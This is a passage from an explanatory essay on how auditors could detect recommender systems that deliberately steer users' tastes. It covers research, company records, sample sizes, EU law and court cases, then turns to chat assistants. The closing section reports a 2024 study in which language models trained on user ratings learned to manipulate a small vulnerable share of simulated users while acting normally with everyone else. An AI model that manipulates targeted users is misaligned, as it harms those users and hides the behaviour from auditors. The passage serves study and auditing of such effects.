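Some researchers openly aim to change users' preferences. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) proposed using a gradual sequence of recommendations to lead users to like items that a platform had chosen in advance. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) tested a similar method with 50 target items over 20 rounds of simulated interaction. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) proposed reaching users through their friends when showing them the item directly doesn't work.

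The current version of this research uses reinforcement learning. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, give the example of a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs people to step beyond their usual habits. Their system plans a path of items, each of which the user is likely to accept, that ends at a target. A science-fiction fan might get *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then a comedy. One of the measures of success is:

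increase in interest = log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)

P is the probability that the user accepts the target. If it rises from 1% to 3%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The probabilities come from a recommender trained on past records, which stands in for the user. A higher score therefore shows only that this recommender gives the target a higher probability for someone who has watched the items on the path. The path may not have changed that person's taste, since people who watch *Zootopia* may already like comedies. Hou and colleagues in effect treat a change in the user's profile as a change in taste.

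This research shows that steering can be an explicit engineering goal, but not that it works on people or that any service uses it. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) mentions both widening narrow interests and placing advertisements more effectively as motives. It adds that most earlier work doesn't make clear how target items are chosen. An auditor who found such a system in use would want to know who picked the target items and why.

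### What company records add

The malleability test can show that a recommender exploits the way tastes change, but not whether anyone at the company knew or wanted this. Company records can help answer that question.

The first thing to look for is the stated objective, preferably in the code that calculates rewards and not only in a presentation about it. A retention target is weak evidence of deliberate steering, since a service can keep its customers by serving them well. If the invented service rewarded growth in the number of true-crime fans, that would be much stronger evidence.

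Launch criteria are the results a company uses to decide whether to release a new version. They matter even if the stated objective is harmless, because repeated launches can select for versions that steer tastes. The auditor should also ask about the versions that were rejected. Suppose the company running the invented service had repeatedly rejected versions that matched users' current tastes better, because true-crime viewing was lower three months later. That pattern would show that the company favored true-crime viewing, even though this wasn't part of any stated objective.

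Some companies also run experiments on habit. If the invented service had boosted true crime for two weeks and then tracked how much of the extra viewing lasted, its staff would have known about any lasting effect. What the company did next would be better evidence of intent, because staff can know about an effect without wanting it. Google measured how people learned to ignore its search ads and then showed fewer of them on mobile phones. Another company could use a similar result to decide which users to target.

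Lawsuits can reveal internal documents that staff never expected outsiders to read, and these may be more candid than published papers. But lawyers choose which documents to show a court, and one employee's remark may not have influenced any decision. The documents may also be about something other than whether a system steers tastes, since a case like the one against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles can focus on features such as autoplay.

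Records alone can lead to both false positives and false negatives. Managers at the invented service might have sent a memo telling engineers to build an audience for its cheap true-crime catalogue, but the engineers may have ignored it, failed, or added a promotional row by hand. Or the files might not mention changing tastes because the effect arose through selection and nobody noticed. The word "discovery" in a planning document could mean helping people find what they already like or creating demand for what the company owns.

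The recommender's behaviour alone can't show whether the steering was deliberate either, because a recommender that learned to steer by accident can make the same recommendations as one that managers designed to steer. The most convincing evidence would connect a human decision to the recommender's response. Suppose the records show that staff at the invented service knew early true-crime viewing led to more renewals, and that they changed the reward in March to exploit this. If the auditor retrains the recommender with the old reward and the 5 points in the malleability test disappear, the March decision caused the steering, and the people who made it knew its likely effect.

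## Reaching a verdict and the limits of outside audits

The auditor must draw a conclusion from the experiments and the company's records. The table shows which conclusion each pattern of results supports and the main reason to doubt that conclusion.

| Pattern | What the auditor finds | Conclusion | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | Extra viewing stops as soon as its cause does | Recent viewing has little effect on later choices | The test may have been too short to reveal a slow habit |
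| Carry-over in the user | Extra viewing lasts even after the service restores the profile | Habit or discovery | Saved choices may be sustaining it |
| Carry-over in the profile | Extra viewing lasts only if the service keeps the updated profile | The recommender changed, and users may not have | An early reset also lets some habit fade |
| Excess shift without steering | Tastes move more than under the baseline, but the recommendations don't depend on how easily tastes change | By-product or discovery | Training may have missed a policy that steers |
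| Excess shift with steering | Tastes move more than under the baseline, and the recommender promotes a genre more when watching it changes tastes | An exploited or intended effect | Real users may not respond as simulated ones do |

Several patterns can occur together. On the invented service, for example, the reset test showed carry-over in both the users and their profiles, which is not evidence for or against steering.

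Of the 8-point rise in true-crime viewing, 2 points would probably have happened anyway, short-horizon personalisation added 4, and the long-horizon objective added the last 2. Only those last 2 points may be steering, because the short-horizon version passed the malleability test. The deployed policy failed the test because it gave true crime 7 extra points of screen space, 5 of which appeared only when viewing changed tastes.

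An auditor can defensibly conclude that the deployed policy steers users towards true crime, and that this steering explains at most about a quarter of the rise. The auditor can't conclude that steering caused five-sevenths of the 2 points, because one result measures screen space among simulated users and the other measures viewing by real ones. Establishing whether the steering was deliberate would require the company's records.

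### How many users a verdict needs

A rough formula gives the number of users needed in each group to compare two groups:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Each user contributes one yes-or-no observation, such as whether they watched true crime on a particular evening. Here p is the share of users who did, and d is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

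On the invented service, 1.5 points of extra viewing remained after the boost ended, and 0.6 points remained after the service restored the profiles. With p at 10%, detecting 1.5 points takes 1.44 / 0.015² = 6,400 users per group, and detecting 0.6 points takes 40,000. Detecting the 0.9 points that depended on the profile takes about 36,000 users in each of four groups, because comparing two differences doubles the number needed per group.

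Observing each user on many evenings reduces these numbers. If the share of evenings spent on true crime has a standard deviation of 20 points across users, as in the earlier examples, the 6,400 falls to about 2,800 and the 40,000 to about 18,000. More evenings per user won't reduce them much further, because the remaining variation comes from lasting differences between people.

Small audits can therefore give false reassurance. With 1,000 users per group and one observation each, an auditor could reliably detect only differences of about 3.8 points or more. The audit would miss a real difference of 2 points about two times in three.

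### Errors that more users cannot fix

Even complete records of a user omit what the user liked before joining, and the first home screen influences everything the user does afterward. The auditor can assign new users to different recommendation policies from their first day and ask them at sign-up what they watch elsewhere, but nobody can recover the earlier preferences of people who joined years ago.

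Spillovers between users are a second source of error. They can pass through the recommender or through people in different groups who share a television or talk about what they watch. If a fifth of the deployed policy's effect reached the comparison group, a true difference of 2 points would look like 1.6. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would reduce the problem, as would training a separate copy of the recommender on each group's records.

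Short trials can underestimate effects that build up over time. At the habit strength used for the invented service, a one-month trial of extra exposure would measure only two-thirds of the six-month effect.

Even a well-run trial can give a wrong estimate of what happens when a company launches a policy for everybody. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) studies Freadom, an app that teaches English to Indian children. An earlier paper on the app, *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022), describes a trial in which personalised recommendations replaced an editors' selection. In the trial reported in the 2026 paper, with 7,750 students, personalising one section of the app raised engagement by 60% in that section and by 14% across the app. An auditor who looked only at the personalised section would have greatly overestimated the effect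 on children's overall use.

After the launch, only students who passed an eligibility threshold received personalised recommendations. The researchers used regression discontinuity, comparing students just above the threshold with those just below it over five months. For students who received personalisation during the launch, the effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. Part of the gap could be due to differences between students near the threshold and the trial's participants.

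The gains came mostly in the students' first weeks and then shrank. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this happened because students used up the content that suited them best. The trial alone would therefore have understated the effect at launch, and a study of only the first few weeks would have overstated how long it lasted. Both measured engagement, so neither shows whether children came to like different stories.

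### What each level of access permits

Few auditors can run all these tests, because most of them depend on the company's cooperation.

| Access | What an auditor can test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Trends in ratings, or in what a site recommends | What each user saw |
| Automated accounts | How a feed responds to behaviour | Human tastes |
| Recruited panels | Interruptions, and feeds that users can choose themselves | Large samples and control over profiles |
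| Platform experiments | Boosts, profile resets and baseline policies | The reason the policy makes its choices |
| Model access | The malleability test | Certainty that simulated users resemble real ones |

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tried to detect engineered tastes from public data by testing whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. He used a measure called barrier to exit, which is how much effort users must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) devised the measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*.

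The calculation starts with a reader's score for a category of book in each period:

score = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × the reader's rating)

It then sets the reader's normal range as within two standard deviations of the recent average score. A preference changes when the score goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller score rises above the range, passes through 12, 9 and 6, and then drops below it, the barrier is 27. If the only score in between is 12, the barrier is 12.

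Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings that some 15 million people gave between 1998 and 2018. Only about 50,000 of these people had rated enough books and changed preference in the required way. Among them, the barrier grew 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years, after he adjusted for how many books each reader rated and for lasting differences between readers and categories.

The trend is clear, but its cause is uncertain. The data don't include recommendations, browsing or unrated purchases. Barriers would also rise if people simply gave higher ratings in later years, or if their tastes changed more slowly for reasons of their own. The few observations from the early years strongly influence the estimated trend. The measure also leaves out everyone who never changed preference, including anyone whom the recommender had trapped completely. Rystrøm acknowledges most of these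 limits and says he did not find a "smoking gun".

Public pages are more useful for studying what a recommender shows. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) found that sponsored recommendations made Amazon's own batteries much easier to reach from other products' pages. The paper suggests comparing what a site promotes with the preferences people report in surveys. A mismatch would show that a site pushes people towards something they don't currently want, but not that they come to want it.

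An auditor can measure a barrier to exit directly by training an automated account on a topic, then counting how many times it must press "Not interested" before the topic falls to the level in a new account's feed. This would measure the system's contribution alone, because the account has no taste of its own. In the earlier TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the button removed most cooking videos from the feed, but Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses it. The button might work better for some topics than for others.

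Harm to users has to be shown separately from the contents of a feed. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies documenting how TikTok can lead children who engage with mental-health videos to depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents told Amnesty that the feed had worsened teenagers' struggles. Their accounts are serious evidence of harm, but they can't establish how those teenagers would have fared with a different feed.

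Researchers can also recruit panels of real users, pay them to leave an app or change feeds, and survey them before and after, as in the experiments on Douyin and X. But these volunteers may differ from other users, and a panel of a few thousand is too small to detect shifts of a point or two. Outside researchers also cannot restore anyone's profile.

A platform's own experiments can solve these problems, and their design sometimes shows what the company wants. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a video platform offered users points for posting videos. The researchers recorded only whether a user posted at least one video, partly because the platform wanted people to develop a habit of creating content and considered one video a week enough. This is direct evidence that a company meant to form a habit. However, the habit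 was posting, and the platform encouraged it with an open reward, so the experiment isn't evidence that the platform secretly steered what people like to watch.

### What European law offers an auditor

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some of this access. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to risks for users and society. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

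The resulting reports may contain little information about how tastes or feeds develop. In its 2025 report, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see. According to Isola, the report gives only limited information about what the app shows after an initial viewing, such as how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition they allow. TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate, but those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. A more relevant measure would be how often users receive several videos on the same sensitive theme in a row, with and without dispersion.

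Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study such risks. This could include results of experiments the platform has already run, but researchers have no right to make it run new ones. Access is also disputed. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* notes that in October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's data. The Commission has stronger powers and can order a very large platform to open its algorithms and explain them. It is therefore better placed than any university to run a malleability test, although it would still need the computing power and the simulated users.

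Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which auditors could use as a baseline policy. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the standard feed or this version for several months without the company's help.

The comparison would measure the effect of personalisation as a whole. On the invented service, that effect would be closer to the 6-point gap between the deployed policy and the editorial feed than to the 2 points that came from the long-horizon objective. The alternative also shares the weakness of popularity and chronological baselines, because past recommendations affect both what is popular and which accounts people follow.

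The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning steering itself. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

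The ban therefore depends on both purpose and effect. It can apply even if the provider did not intend the distortion, but a technique that is not subliminal must be deceptive or purposefully manipulative. It is unclear how this applies to an exploited effect, where training produced a technique that nobody planned. The ban probably would not cover the invented service anyway, because an extra 2 points of true-crime viewing is hard to describe as significant harm.

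### How authorities have judged real platforms

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, objecting to its infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change the app's basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scrolling, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

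*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called this picture of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company faces a fine of up to 6% of its parent ByteDance's worldwide turnover. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman argues that the Commission is in effect telling TikTok to make a less attractive app.

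In July the Commission added findings on the protection of minors, and in November it added findings on "rabbit holes". TikTok rejected the November findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The February and November findings are both preliminary.

The Commission drew its February findings from TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, along with existing research and interviews with experts. Its published summary mentions no experiment that compared the deployed feed with a baseline. Without one, the Commission can't establish how much of the compulsive use comes from the recommender and how much from autoplay or endless scrolling, or whether users' tastes changed. It may not need such an experiment to show that TikTok assessed its risks badly.

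The Los Angeles verdict of March 2026 for K.G.M. against Meta and Google awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July. The trial could not show how K.G.M. would have fared without autoplay or recommendations, because nobody can observe that for a single person. An experiment that removed one feature at a time for many young users could estimate each feature's average effect, and so make claims about a single user more or less plausible.

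A later federal case could have tested intent more directly. The states suing Meta alleged that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 and ended about a week later, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not yet testified. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also agreed to time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts. The settlement may change how children use the apps, but it left the allegation of deliberate design undecided.

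### Mirrors and influence

In August 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila took a very different view of what feeds do, holding that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He was ruling on SB 976, a California law that stops companies from giving minors feeds based on their personal information or past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that this violated their freedom of speech because a feed expresses their judgement about what a user will find interesting, but Davila refused to block the law.

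Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, gives the judge's example of a platform that promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. Lawyers have criticised the judge's reasoning. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes that he did not focus on the many steps behind a feed, and AEI calls his distinction between personalising a feed and moderating content tenuous.

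Davila again refused to block the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law violates teenagers' own rights (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). In October California asked a federal appeals court to uphold the restrictions. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's claim that personalised feeds are "habit-forming".

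Good evidence supports the mirror view. In the Netflix study, the Indian feed experiment and the Chinese bedtime campaign, what looked like influence seems to have been at least partly users' existing tastes.

The argument for shaping is that a feed based on past behaviour partly reflects the recommender's earlier choices, as with the accounts that people on X followed after trying the algorithmic feed. In the California case, the companies told the court that people had chosen engagement as the algorithms' objective. Over a long horizon, that objective can reward steering users' preferences.

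Calling a recommender a "mirror" can mean that it chooses items only to match users' existing interests, which the malleability test can check. It can also mean that the feed leaves those interests unchanged, which requires a comparison with a baseline to check. Davila had neither the test nor a baseline, and he didn't need them to decide whether a feed expresses a message, so his ruling is weak evidence about whether feeds change tastes. The term fairly describes much of what people choose on a given evening, but it can't explain how they developed the interests behind those choices.

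If courts let California's law stand, it could provide some of the missing evidence. Minors without a parent's consent would get unpersonalised feeds, and many would gain access to personalised ones at 18. An auditor could compare people just before and just after that birthday, much as the Freadom researchers used their eligibility threshold. Other changes, such as leaving school, also happen at 18, and some teenagers would lie about their age, but a sudden change in what people chose to watch at exactly that age would still be informative.

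### How far the tests apply to chat assistants

A chat assistant writes its replies instead of choosing them from a catalogue, and it may store information about the user between conversations. It can influence the user's tastes and opinions, and also how much the user wants to talk to it. Some of the tests for recommenders apply to it better than others.

Interruptions work much as before. Researchers could withdraw an assistant from randomly chosen users for a month and measure how much they use it afterwards. A company could also restore an old copy of the assistant's memory, which takes the place of the profile. A viewer probably wouldn't notice a restored profile on a video service, but someone whose assistant forgets last week's conversation will notice at once and may trust it less. Use could then fall because of the reset itself, so a fall would not show that memory had sustained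 the habit.

Giving every group the same final test is harder with an assistant than with a video service. The video service can show everybody the same home screen, but an assistant's replies depend on what the user writes. The closest equivalent would be to give all groups the same assistant, without memory, for a final week and compare what they ask for and how long they use it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. People who chose to use it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The study randomised the style and topic of the conversations but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Telling fans from habits in viewing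 records is difficult for the same reason. Randomly limiting or encouraging daily use would help separate the effects of use from existing differences between heavy and light users.

Developers can train assistants on users' approval, much as they train recommenders on engagement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on positive ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

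This resembles a positive result in the weaker version of the malleability test. But the models gained from users' immediate ratings, so the experiment shows targeted manipulation rather than an attempt to change what users would want later. Such targeting would also be hard to detect in an average. If a real assistant changed the behaviour of 2% of its users by 20 percentage points and left the rest alone, the average change would be 0.4 percentage points. If the behaviour had a starting rate of 10%, an auditor would need about 90,000 users per group to detect that change.

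A full malleability test would require training one assistant on simulated users who grow attached to it and another on users who never do. Retraining a large model from scratch would be very expensive, but the auditor might need to repeat only the final stage, in which the model learns from feedback. A harder problem is making the simulated users realistic. A simulated viewer only has to pick from a list of titles, while a simulated user of an assistant has to hold conversations for weeks and become attached, or not, as a person would.
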